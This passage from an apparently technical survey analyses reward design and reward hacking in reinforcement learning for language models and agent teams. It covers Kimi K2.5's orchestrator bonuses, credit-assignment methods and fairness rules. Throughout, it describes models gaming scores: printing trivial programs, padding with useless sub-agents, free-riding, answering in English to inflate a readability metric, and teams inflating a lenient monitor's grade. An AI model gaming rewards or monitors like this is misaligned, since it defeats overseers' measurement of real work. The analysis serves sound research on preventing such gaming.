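|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.28 | +0.57 | +0.85 |
| −10 | +0.56 | +0.58 | +0.60 |

When a failed attempt scores −10, training rewards the three valid attempts almost equally. The agent learns to submit something, but as long as some attempts fail, it learns little about doing the task well.

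A score can be gamed even if it ranks outcomes in the right order. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which a single model, Qwen3-4B, was trained to write Lua programs. Normally a program earned 1 point for passing every test and nothing otherwise. In two other runs, a program that gave a wrong answer but finished without an error earned 0.2. On held-out problems from the same source as the training problems, 24.8% of programs passed with the normal reward, compared with 13.3% and 15.6% in the other two runs. The models in those runs often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing "0".

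On a second benchmark, the pass rate fell from 23.0% to 18.6% and 20.2%. This is weaker evidence because two other runs with the same main settings and no partial credit scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The drop on the held-out problems is much larger, and the models' programs show how it happened.

A data-science agent could do the equivalent by submitting the same prediction for every row. The DSBench formula would score this as zero if the baseline were the best constant prediction. But it would also give no credit to an agent that had just learned to produce a valid file, which is the problem partial credit is meant to solve.

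### Scoring by the weakest task

Fair metrics leave open how to weigh one type of task against another. Li, Ren and Yan say that epoch 11 maximises the fair metrics for both types, but their own results show lower fair errors in regression at epoch 21. Epoch 11 is still a reasonable choice if balance matters more than the last gains in regression. A score can build in that preference by using the weaker type, or partly build it in with the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Applied to the team's success rates, these rules give:

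| Success rate | Epoch 0 | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 50.0% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Geometric mean of the two types | 52.3% | 70.2% | 61.9% |
| Weaker type | 43.8% | 56.2% | 43.8% |

All three peak at epoch 11, but only the last reveals that one type of task ended where it began.

Benchmarks that test how well agents speed up programs often use geometric means. A single zero makes the mean zero, so designers must decide how to handle failures. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) averages only the solved tasks and reports the success rate alongside the mean. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), which tests agents on computer architecture, also averages only valid designs, but adds a win rate that counts failures as losses. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) reports the share of all tasks on which an agent's program is correct and exceeds a given speed.

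*Accelerate Bench* (2026) counts a failed attempt as no speedup, and which agent leads depends on how the results are averaged. Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean speedup, 2.13 times, while GPT-6 Astra leads on the main score, the average share of running time saved. The geometric mean can favour the less balanced agent. For example, if an agent makes one program ten times faster and leaves another unchanged, its geometric mean is 3.2 and it saves an average of 45% of the running time. An agent that makes both programs 2.5 times faster has a lower geometric mean, 2.5, but saves an average of 60%.

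These methods all evaluate finished work. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, instead tested worst-task scoring as a training objective, again on single models. They first gave more weight to whichever task had the lowest reward, but nearly all the weight went to one task until another became worse. An arithmetic game called Countdown received almost none for long periods. In their final method, they therefore also took into account how fast each task was improving.

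The method also had to change how it samples prompts. A prompt provides no training signal when all its outputs earn the same reward, and such prompts were far more common among pattern puzzles than among logic puzzles. Extra weight on the pattern puzzles would therefore have had less effect than intended, so the method keeps drawing prompts until each task supplies its intended share of useful ones.

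With nine tasks and a 3-billion-parameter model, the strongest setting raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 percentage points over GRPO and by 6 over DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards uninformative prompts. Average accuracy fell as the emphasis on the worst task increased. This trade-off does not always occur, since with only three tasks the method improved the worst task without lowering the average.

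Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, apply a softer version of the idea to several metrics on the same task. They trained single models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, format and length, and raised the weight of metrics that were lagging, unstable or no longer improving. For Qwen3-4B, averaged over three benchmarks, the results were:

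| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The plain average ranks the model that lost accuracy above the one that gained it, while the lowest metric ranks them the other way round. With a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, the adaptive weights raised accuracy only from 15.9 to 18.6. (A strict minimum of two rewards falls outside the proof by Li, Woo and colleagues that training drifts towards the easier one, because that proof covers rules that pay for success on one reward alone.)

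Worst-task training also needs scores that are comparable across tasks. Ramesh and colleagues used answers that a program could check and left other kinds of reward to future work. If a coach gives the scores instead, and marks classification a point lower than equally good regression work, classification will look like the weakest task, and training will keep shifting towards it even after the team does both equally well.

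## Paying an orchestrator for parallel work: Kimi K2.5

A coach or a fair metric scores the quality of a team's work, but designers can also reward how the team works, for instance by giving it credit for doing several things at once. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, did this when it trained a model to divide tasks among many helpers. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), identifies the reward hacking that such a reward invites, in which the model starts helpers it doesn't need. Zhang calls the system the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator in the survey's collection, but treats Moonshot's figures as company-reported rather than independently reproduced.

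### The orchestrator and its sub-agents

In the system, called Agent Swarm, one model acts as the orchestrator. It can use tools itself or create sub-agents, write each one an instruction and collect the results. According to Kimi's launch post for K2.5, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls on one task, and nobody defines the sub-agents' roles in advance. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* gives the example of finding the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. A swarm can search many niches at once instead of one after another, as a single agent would.

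The training method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats their answers as inputs to the orchestrator, like search results. The Kimi Team chose this design to avoid the credit assignment problem and to keep training stable. It also narrows the opportunities for reward hacking, because frozen sub-agents cannot learn to exploit the reward. The orchestrator still can, through the number of sub-agents it starts and the work it gives them.

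### Why the reward has three parts

The orchestrator's reward is a weighted sum:

reward = λ₁ × parallel bonus + λ₂ × finish bonus + task performance

Task performance measures how well the orchestrator solved the whole task. If it were the only reward term, the orchestrator might never learn to delegate. Early in training, the orchestrator delegates badly and scores lower than when it works alone, so training makes delegation rarer before it can improve. Moonshot calls this serial collapse. The parallel bonus counters it by rewarding the orchestrator for starting sub-agents.

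But an orchestrator can collect the bonus by starting sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism. The finish bonus, which depends on the share of sub-agents that complete their subtasks, is supposed to prevent it. A sub-agent with a vague or impossible instruction will probably not finish, so starting it lowers the share.

The orchestrator writes the subtasks, so it can earn the finish bonus by assigning trivial ones, such as looking up today's date. As a last step, Moonshot therefore anneals both weights, gradually lowering them to zero during training. After that, only task performance counts.

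### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the parallel bonus is a tenth of a point for each sub-agent, up to 1, and the finish bonus is the share of sub-agents that finish, or 0 if there are no sub-agents. Both weights start at 0.3. Task performance is the share of tasks solved. These rules and all the figures below are invented.

| Strategy | Sub-agents that finish | Task performance only | With parallel bonus | With both bonuses | Both at half weight |
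|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | none started | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delegates badly | 2 of 4 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Delegates well | 3 of 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Pads with vague subtasks | 2 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Pads with trivial subtasks | 10 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.75 |

Without bonuses, a beginner that delegates badly gets a lower reward than one that works alone, so it stops delegating. The parallel bonus makes bad delegation score higher than working alone, but it also makes both kinds of padding score higher than good delegation. Adding the finish bonus moves good delegation above vague padding, but trivial padding has the highest reward, 1.05. At half weight, good delegation scores slightly higher than the alternatives. At zero weight, the rewards match the "task performance only" column, and padding scores lower than working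 alone.

The example also shows that annealing the weights to zero could still fail if they fall too slowly or too early. Trivial padding beats good delegation while both weights are above about 0.18, and beats working alone until they fall below 0.025. An orchestrator that spends most of its training on padding may have had little practice at real delegation by the time padding scores worse than working alone. Working alone is then the best strategy it knows, and it ends in the serial collapse that the bonuses were meant to prevent. If the weights fall too early, it may collapse before it has learned to delegate.

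### What annealing depends on

Annealing the bonus weights works better with Moonshot's training algorithm than it would with GRPO. Moonshot compares each run's reward with the mean for the same task, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation. If four runs all fail and one receives a bonus of 0.01, GRPO's division gives that run as large an advantage as it would get for being the only correct one. Moonshot's formula gives it an advantage of only +0.0075, which shrinks as the weights fall. Under GRPO, whenever all runs at a task performed equally well, the bonus would have the same effect at any weight above zero.

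Delegation must also help the orchestrator solve tasks after the bonuses for delegating end. Moonshot wrote training tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time within fixed limits on steps and tool calls, such as searching many independent sources or downloading many files. The prompts do not tell the orchestrator to delegate, but an orchestrator that delegates well will solve more of the tasks. If most of the tasks had been short questions that one agent could answer, training would have done little to keep the orchestrator delegating after the bonuses ended.

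The method suits a metric that designers care about only as a means to something else. Parallel work is useful to Moonshot if it makes answers better or faster, so Moonshot can remove the bonus once the orchestrator has learned to work in parallel. Users still want short answers after training ends, so the Kimi Team used a different method, called Toggle, to shorten the outputs of a single model, K2 Thinking. Toggle alternates between training phases with and without a length limit, and it applies the limit only to problems that the model already solves often enough (a form of gating). Outputs became 25% to 30% shorter on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Models trained earlier with a rigid limit could not make good use of extra length when they were allowed it.

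Another orchestrator reward, from *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), caps the bonus for parallel calls. It adds together terms for task accuracy, output format, diversity and efficiency. Half of the diversity term is a fixed reward for making enough parallel calls, so calls beyond the threshold don't increase it. The other half rewards combinations of tools. But the full diversity term is worth as much as a correct answer, so if the other terms are equal, a wrong answer with full marks for diversity scores the same as a right answer with none.

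### Counting only the longest branch

Moonshot's other safeguard is the way it counts steps. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of sub-agents that work at the same time. The length of a stage is the orchestrator's own steps, usually one, plus those of the slowest sub-agent in the group. Adding up the stages gives the critical steps:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running sub-agent)

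If an orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the run takes 53 steps in total. Only 31 are critical, the orchestrator's one and the longest sub-agent's 30. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 15 steps would reduce the critical steps to 16 and leave the total about the same. A single agent doing all 52 steps of work would use 52 critical steps. Under a limit of 40 critical steps, it would run out before finishing, while either way of delegating would fit.

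The Kimi Team limited critical steps in both training and evaluation, which rewards the orchestrator for dividing work evenly. Padding the work with pointless sub-agents doesn't lower the number of critical steps, but often it doesn't raise it either. If the orchestrator adds five such sub-agents that take two steps each, the number stays at 31, because the 30-step job is still the longest. Padding raises it only by lengthening the longest branch or adding a separate stage.

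This leaves a gap after the bonuses end. An orchestrator that has learned to start a few useless sub-agents alongside the useful ones loses nothing by continuing, provided that they don't make its answers worse. Neither task performance nor critical steps would train the habit away, although somebody has to pay for the computing. (The help page warns users that swarm tasks consume significantly more credits than standard ones. That would be true without any padding.)

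### How strong the evidence is

K2.5 performs better as a swarm than as a single agent. It scored 78.4% versus 60.6% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and 79.0% versus 72.7% on WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering. On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. Part of the BrowseComp gain comes from a weak comparison. The single agent scored 74.9% when it could discard old material as its working memory filled up, which cuts the swarm's lead from 17.8 percentage points to 3.5.

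These results compare a swarm with a single agent, so they don't show whether the reward design prevented padding. Showing that would require comparing orchestrators trained with different rewards, but the report's main text includes no run without the finish bonus and none with constant weights. It also gives no figures for how common spurious parallelism was before or after the remedies.

Nor does it publish the starting weights or how fast they fell. Even the two bonuses have only short descriptions, so it is unclear whether the parallel bonus has an upper limit or what counts as finishing a subtask. The report describes a payment for starting sub-agents, whereas Moonshot AI's help page speaks of the "true parallelism achieved", which would be harder to fake. *open parl*, a software package from outside Moonshot, uses a different formula with no finish bonus:

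reward = λ × parallel bonus + (1 − λ) × success × quality

In this formula, λ falls from 0.1 to 0. If the parallel bonus is at most 1, an orchestrator that adds as much needless parallel work as possible could lose up to 11 percentage points of task performance and still outscore one that works alone. Moonshot's report and current launch post do not contain the formula, so its numbers cannot stand in for the details missing from the official account.

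Moonshot's training curves show accuracy and the amount of parallel work rising together. This is encouraging if parallel work kept rising after the bonuses ended, because the orchestrator would then have been delegating to get better results. But without the schedule for removing the bonuses, readers can't tell which part of the curve they were still influencing.

An outside test suggests that running more agents doesn't necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures both the average number of sub-agents running at once and how much time the parallel work saves compared with doing the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 had the highest average number of sub-agents but did not save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This shows why a count of active sub-agents makes a poor reward, though it doesn't show that K2.5 was padding, since uneven subtasks or unnecessary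 waiting would have the same effect.

Moonshot has since enlarged the swarm without announcing a change to the reward. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the maximum to 300 sub-agents. The swarm now runs on Kimi K3. The help page still describes PARL with frozen sub-agents and the same three rewards, but omits the annealing. Kimi's launch post for K3 (2026) does not discuss the orchestrator's reward, and the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions reinforcement learning only in general terms.

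### Five ways to game a team's reward

Zhang lists five kinds of reward hacking in agent teams. One of them, pseudo-parallelism, is the same problem as Moonshot's spurious parallelism, and the remedies tried so far are the finish bonus, annealing and critical steps. Another possible remedy, penalising sub-agents whose work looks redundant, could do harm. In *Parason*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied single models' reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. In DeepSeek-V4's reasoning, 65.5% of the steps that could run in parallel were competing attempts at the same thing, and 34.5% were separate parts of the problem. Most such attempts may lead nowhere, but they help the model find one that works, and a rule against duplicated work would punish them along with the padding.

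Free-riding calls for better credit assignment. PARL avoids the problem among its sub-agents by not training them.

Agents can also send more or longer messages than the work needs, which raises their reward if the scorer treats a lot of discussion as evidence of good cooperation. One counter is to penalize length, as *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* does in its efficiency term. Agent Swarm's structure limits the damage because sub-agents keep their working notes to themselves and return only the results relevant to the task.

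Rewarding tool use risks encouraging needless tool calls. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* creates this incentive with its bonus for combining tools, and its efficiency term has to offset it. Moonshot's critical-steps metric would count a wasteful call in the longest branch but not one in a shorter branch.

The last item on Zhang's list is a judge that changes during training along with the model it scores. Both can come to favour the same mistakes, so the score rises without any improvement that an outsider would recognise. Moonshot faces a version of this risk because Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, criticised its own open-ended writing to produce a reward. For K2.5, the Kimi Team used several alternative rubrics, partly to reduce reward hacking. Using different rubrics makes it harder for a model to score well with a single trick, but it cannot correct an error that the judge makes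 under every rubric. Correcting that error requires a fixed test or a judge that training does not change.

Most of these remedies add another weight for designers to tune by hand, as with the methods throughout Zhang's survey. In the invented example, halving two weights changed the winning strategy from padding to good delegation. PARL needs a starting value and a rate of decline for each bonus. Zhang also found no method in the collection that explicitly trains the decision to stop work. In its own tests, Moonshot simply set limits, which on BrowseComp were 15 steps for the orchestrator and 100 for each sub-agent.

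## Dividing one team reward among several agents

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, but when several agents train together, designers need a rule for dividing the team's reward. A poor rule can increase an agent's reward while the team does worse. A coach like the one in MAPPA decides the division by judgement, while the alternatives below use formulas.

### Free-riding in a team of two

Suppose a researcher agent and an editor agent answer questions together. They solve 70% of the questions when both work, 60% when only the researcher works, 20% when only the editor works, and none when both are idle. A length penalty takes 0.08 points from any agent that works instead of sending an empty message.

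If the agents split the team's score equally, each gets 0.35, which leaves the editor with 0.27 after the penalty. When the editor idles, the team's score falls to 0.60, but the editor still gets half, 0.30, with no penalty. The editor gains 0.03 by idling, while the team loses 0.10 points of performance and avoids only 0.08 in penalties.

Many language-model teams give every agent the full score instead of splitting it. In this example, the editor then nets 0.62 by working and 0.60 by idling, so it no longer gains by idling. But the training signal is weak. Suppose a solved question earns 1 and a failed one 0, and the editor works in half of a large group of runs. GRPO gives each success an advantage of about +0.73 and each failure about −1.36. An idle editor still ends up in a successful run 60% of the time, and training reinforces its idleness each time. Averaged over many runs, working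 gets an advantage of +0.10 and idling −0.10. This favors working, but a small bias elsewhere in the training method could easily outweigh it.

### Three ways to divide the reward

An agent's difference reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent. If a team scores 0.70, but would have scored 0.20 without its researcher and 0.60 without its editor, the researcher gets 0.50 and the editor gets 0.10.

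The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team. The researcher adds 0.60 if it joins first and 0.50 if it joins second, an average of 0.55. The editor adds 0.20 if it joins first and 0.10 if it joins second, an average of 0.15.

| Rule | Researcher | Editor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
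| Difference reward | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

With a penalty of 0.08, the editor gains by working under either the difference reward or the Shapley value. A penalty of 0.12 would exceed the 0.10 that its work adds. The difference reward would then correctly favor idling, but the Shapley value of 0.15 would still favor working. An advantage of the Shapley value is that the shares always add up to the team's score.

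Difference rewards work badly when agents duplicate one another. If either of two agents could solve a question alone, removing one changes nothing, so both get 0, whereas the Shapley value gives each half the reward. But calculating Shapley values exactly for ten agents requires scores for 1,024 possible teams, compared with 11 for difference rewards.

### Agents that stop contributing

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found "lazy agents" in ReMA, an earlier system for solving mathematics problems. In ReMA, a meta-thinking agent plans and a reasoning agent calculates, taking turns. They share one set of weights, and every turn in a run gets the same advantage. After training, the reasoning agent often sent blank messages or repeated the plan, leaving the meta-thinking agent to do almost all the work.

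To measure an agent's influence, the researchers hid one of its messages from the model and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had considerable influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during ReMA's training. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. The difference is only three problems, but training should have raised accuracy. Telling the trained agents not to give trivial responses brought accuracy to 75.6%.

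Zhang and colleagues blame the agent's laziness on the training formula, which divides each run's update by the number of turns in that run. Suppose a run with a lazy agent takes two turns, a run with a diligent one takes six, and both succeed with an advantage of +1. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the two-turn run and 1/6 in the six-turn run, so training reinforces the lazy choice three times as strongly.

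This explains less than they suggest. They write that the formula also punishes a short run less when both runs fail, but their theorem implies the opposite, since the short run gets −1/2 and the long run only −1/6. If lazy and diligent runs succeed equally often, the two effects should roughly cancel, because the advantages in a group average zero.

Their experiments make a better case. Their method, Dr. MAMR, drops the division by turns and adds two rewards. One pays an agent for influencing the next message. The other pays the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work and starting again, if this makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. These are the average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks, for two sizes of Qwen2.5:

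| Method | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent trained with GRPO | 55.08% | 58.05% |
| ReMA | 51.97% | 57.24% |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.43% | 62.49% |

The researchers also undid one change at a time in the 7B system and tested it on four of the benchmarks. The full method averaged 50.0%. Restoring the division by turns lowered this to 45.0%, removing the influence reward to 43.6%, and removing the restart reward to 47.2%. The division seems to be harmful, though the theorem doesn't fully explain why.

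Influence is another proxy, however. A confident mistake can change the next message as much as a correct calculation, and an agent could raise its influence by writing text that its partner tends to copy. The reward for a correct final answer limits this but may not prevent it. (The published influence formula also gives a lower value to a message that made the next one more likely, so anyone reusing it should check the sign.)

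### Removing one worker at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tests a method called SHARP on teams in which a planner delegates subtasks to workers that use tools. The planner and workers share one set of weights. The name SHARP refers to Shapley values, but the method approximates them with a difference reward. After each run, it masks one worker's contribution and checks whether the final answer is still correct:

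credit = correctness of the full run − correctness without the worker

A worker gets a credit of +1 if the team succeeded but would have failed without it, −1 if the team failed but would have succeeded without it, and 0 otherwise. Each agent's total reward is a weighted sum of the team's correctness, its own credit and a score for making valid tool calls.

The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. Adding useless workers lowers this average, which discourages the padding that Moonshot worried about. But a planner that answers a question alone gets no credit from this term, so it could get more by handing a worker a necessary step that it could have done itself.

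With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks of difficult research questions. That is about 6% higher than the 30.81 averaged by MATPO, the strongest competing method, which gives every agent the same outcome reward. The abstract reports an average improvement of 14.05% over multi-agent methods, but some of those methods involve no training.

On one benchmark, MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00% without individual credit, 47.60% with credit only for the planner, 48.00% with credit only for the workers, and 50.76% with both. Crediting both raised accuracy by 3.76 points, more than twice the 1.60 points that the separate gains add up to, perhaps because better plans and better workers make each other more effective. The experiment should be repeated to confirm an interaction this large.

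SHARP reduced the share of harmful workers from 5.48% to 4.40% and raised the share of useful ones from 11.03% to 12.96%. The other 83% or so did not affect whether the answer was correct. Some of them may have been idle, but others may have duplicated useful work. If two workers find the same fact, masking either one leaves the answer correct, so both get zero credit. Masking also leaves the other agents' messages unchanged, so a worker can lose credit for a discovery that a later agent repeated. An exact Shapley value would give both of the duplicating workers some credit, but computing it would take many more evaluations.

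### Comparing an agent with itself

Feng and colleagues change the comparison and leave the reward undivided. Their method, Dr. MAS, normalises the team's reward separately for each agent, using only the steps on which that agent acted:

advantage = (team reward − agent's mean) / agent's standard deviation

For example, a team might attempt one question four times, succeeding in the first three runs and failing in the last. It calls its search agent only in the last two runs, perhaps because the evidence looked thin. The group's mean reward is 0.75, so GRPO gives the search agent an advantage of +0.58 for the successful run and −1.73 for the failed one. On average, training then discourages whatever the search agent does. Dr. MAS uses the search agent's own mean reward, 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1, which compares a good search with a bad one.

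The researchers tested this on a team with a search agent, an answer agent and a verifier that decides whether the team needs more evidence. When each agent had its own copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the team trained with ordinary GRPO stopped calling the search agent, which the researchers attribute to large, erratic updates. Its average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 28.0%, compared with 42.1% for a single trained agent and 43.8% for the team trained with Dr. MAS. Using each agent's own mean with the group's standard deviation gave 39.1%, while using the group's mean with each agent's own standard deviation gave 42.9%, so most of the benefit came from adjusting the scale of the updates.

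Most of the 15.2% gain on search tasks reported in the abstract comes from this one failure. That figure compares averages over four set-ups, and without the one that collapsed, the gain is 4.8%. In mathematics, where nothing similar happened, the gain is 5.6%.

Dr. MAS can prevent training from driving a useful agent out of the team, but it doesn't stop free-riding, because an idle agent in a successful run still gets a positive advantage. If every agent acts exactly once in every run, each agent's reward mean and standard deviation equal the group's, so the method is identical to GRPO. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that credit assignment remains unsolved.

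### Earlier attempts to make rewards fair

Before language-model teams, researchers trained small neural networks to share limited resources, and some rewarded the agents for ending up with similar amounts. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a "fair-efficient" reward:

reward = (team average / maximum) / (0.1 + |own average / team average − 1|)

The averages cover the rewards received so far, and the maximum is the most an agent can earn in one step. If the maximum is 1 and the team average is 0.25, an agent whose average equals the team's gets 2.5. An agent 20% above or below the team average gets only 0.83. An agent that is ahead can therefore gain by letting others collect rewards.

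In one experiment, four agents shared a resource that only one could use at a time. Self-interested agents kept it busy 96% of the time, but the least successful agent got nothing. The fair-efficient method lowered utilisation to 90%, and it reduced the coefficient of variation of the agents' rewards (their standard deviation divided by their mean) from 1.57 to 0.17. These results also depended on giving each agent a controller that switched between separately trained behaviours. Without this arrangement, utilisation was only 57%.

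In another experiment, fairness did not reduce output. Five agents each made a different part of a product, so the agent with the fewest parts limited how many products the team could complete. Self-interested agents completed 19 products, and fair-efficient agents completed 48. When every agent received the team's average reward, the busiest agent made 71 parts but the team completed only 9 products.

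A second approach uses the generalised Gini welfare function, a weighted sum that gives the worst-off agent the largest weight. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 score 0.40, while two rewards of 0.45 score 0.45, so the equal outcome ranks higher even though its total is 0.1 lower. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adopts this function because it favours transfers from better-off to worse-off users but never favours a result that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) applied functions of this kind to teams, with one part of each agent's network devoted to efficiency and another to equity. They report improvements over earlier methods on both.

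This research continues, although recent papers such as *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treat fairness as a balance between objectives. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a difficulty that would also affect language-model teams. Suppose two agents take turns, so that one gets the whole reward in the first run and the other gets it in the second. With the weights above, each run scores 1/3. But each agent averages 0.5 over the two runs, and those averages score 0.5. A method that scores runs one at a time, as GRPO does, would penalise this arrangement even though it is fair in the long run.

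Research on language-model teams has focused on assigning credit rather than on fairness among agents. Zhang sorts the rewards in the survey into eight families, none of which is defined by fairness.

### Sharing a gamed score

Equal rewards helped in the factory because its output depended on the weakest agent, but they offer no protection when the score itself is wrong. Suppose a language-model judge now scores the researcher and editor. At first its score is 0.70, and the team solves 70% of the questions. The agents then learn to add invented references, which the judge doesn't check. The score rises to 0.90, but the team solves only 50% of the questions. Each agent's share of the reward rises from 0.35 to 0.45. Because the shares are still equal, a measure of fairness wouldn't detect the problem.

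Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of language models on one joint reward, arguing that individual rewards need careful design for each role and can set agents against each other. In one task, two agents wrote a short and a long summary of the same Reddit post. The score combined the summaries' lengths, the overlap in their vocabulary and their use of transition words. Untrained agents working in parallel earned a normalised score of 23.2%, and the trained pair earned 94.5%. None of these metrics measures the summaries' accuracy, and Liu and colleagues describe them as simple approximations of a fuller reward model. The results don't show that accuracy fell, but if it had, both agents would still have received the same high reward.

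*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park's 2026 student project for a Stanford course, examined whether dividing the reward differently would limit gaming. Park trained teams of three Llama-3.1-8B agents to write code. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, read each team's discussion and program and gave a reward between 0 and 1, without seeing the results of the tests that measured whether the program worked.

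Park compared three rules. Under the joint rule, every agent received the monitor's whole score. Under the counterfactual rule, a form of difference reward, Park replaced one agent's contribution with a newly sampled one and credited the agent with the change in the monitor's score. Under the third rule, the monitor graded each agent separately. These are the results on 50 new problems, averaged over five training runs, with standard errors:

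| Rule | Programs that passed | Monitor's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Joint reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Separate grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

The joint team is a real case of agents sharing an inflated score equally. Each of the three agents received 0.75 on average, although only half their programs worked. The monitor scored leniently, giving failed programs an average of 0.61 and working ones 0.73. Its explanation for one failed program praised the team's discussion and peer review.

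The smaller gap under counterfactual credit is promising but hard to explain. The rule measures changes in the monitor's score, so an agent still gets credit for a misleading comment that raises the score. Perhaps changing one agent's messages has little effect on the general impression of good teamwork, so no single agent earns much credit for creating it.

In the rule as Park describes it, an agent's credit is multiplied by the team's advantage. Taken literally, this means an agent that lowered the score in a below-average run would receive a positive update, because its credit and the team's advantage are both negative. An ordinary difference reward would discourage that agent.

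The evidence that counterfactual credit reduced the gap is stronger than the evidence that it improved the code. Its 0.10 lead over the joint rule in working programs is only about one and a half standard errors. Park did not test the untrained team on the new problems, so it is unclear how much of each gap training created. The study also used one pair of models.

Park replaced one trained agent at a time with its untrained version and concluded that free-riding does not seem to explain the gaming. In the three-agent teams, the monitor's score changed by 0.03 or less. But the score would also change little if the replaced agent had been contributing little, so the test cannot rule out free-riding.

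## Translation training in which readability displaced accuracy

Dr. MAS normalises a team's reward separately for each agent, because agents can differ in the average and spread of their rewards. Metrics differ in the same way, and when GRPO adds them, the one with the largest spread can outweigh the rest. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with single models. They trained several language models to translate English into accurate and readable Japanese, and one stopped writing in Japanese, which raised its readability score.

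### Readability without Japanese

The reward was the sum of two automatic scores, both roughly between 0 and 1. BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with a reference translation, scored accuracy. jReadability, a tool developed for teaching Japanese, scored how easy the text was to read.

One prompt asked for an easily readable Japanese version of a sentence about how technology has changed our lives over the past decade, with many people working from home. After GRPO training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct replied in English that "our lives have changed a lot because of technology". It had simplified the sentence and dropped the part about working from home, but had not translated anything. This reply scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, a total of 1.56. A genuine Japanese translation, from a model trained with the researchers' own method, scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total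 of only 1.09. (It was not perfect either, since it had people working from "homework".)

Both metrics scored the English reply too high. English text contains no difficult Japanese words, so jReadability rated it very easy. BLEURT scored the English reply only 0.12 points lower than the translation, far too little to offset the gain in readability.

On the full test set, GRPO raised Llama's readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, which judged both qualities together, gave the trained model a win rate of 35.6% against the untrained one, where 50% would mean they were equally good.

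The trade-off worsened when GRPO compared more outputs for each prompt. With Sarashina, a model specialised in Japanese, readability rose from 0.77 to 0.87 as the number of outputs grew from two to six, while accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

### Why the metric with the larger spread wins

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes all the advantages in a group by the same factor, so it cannot correct an imbalance between the metrics. Ichihara and colleagues prove that in a very large group, each metric's correlation with the advantage is:

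correlation = (σ² + C) / (σ × σ_total)

Here σ is the metric's standard deviation, σ_total is the standard deviation of the sum, and C is the sum of the metric's covariances with the other metrics. The covariance of two metrics is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.

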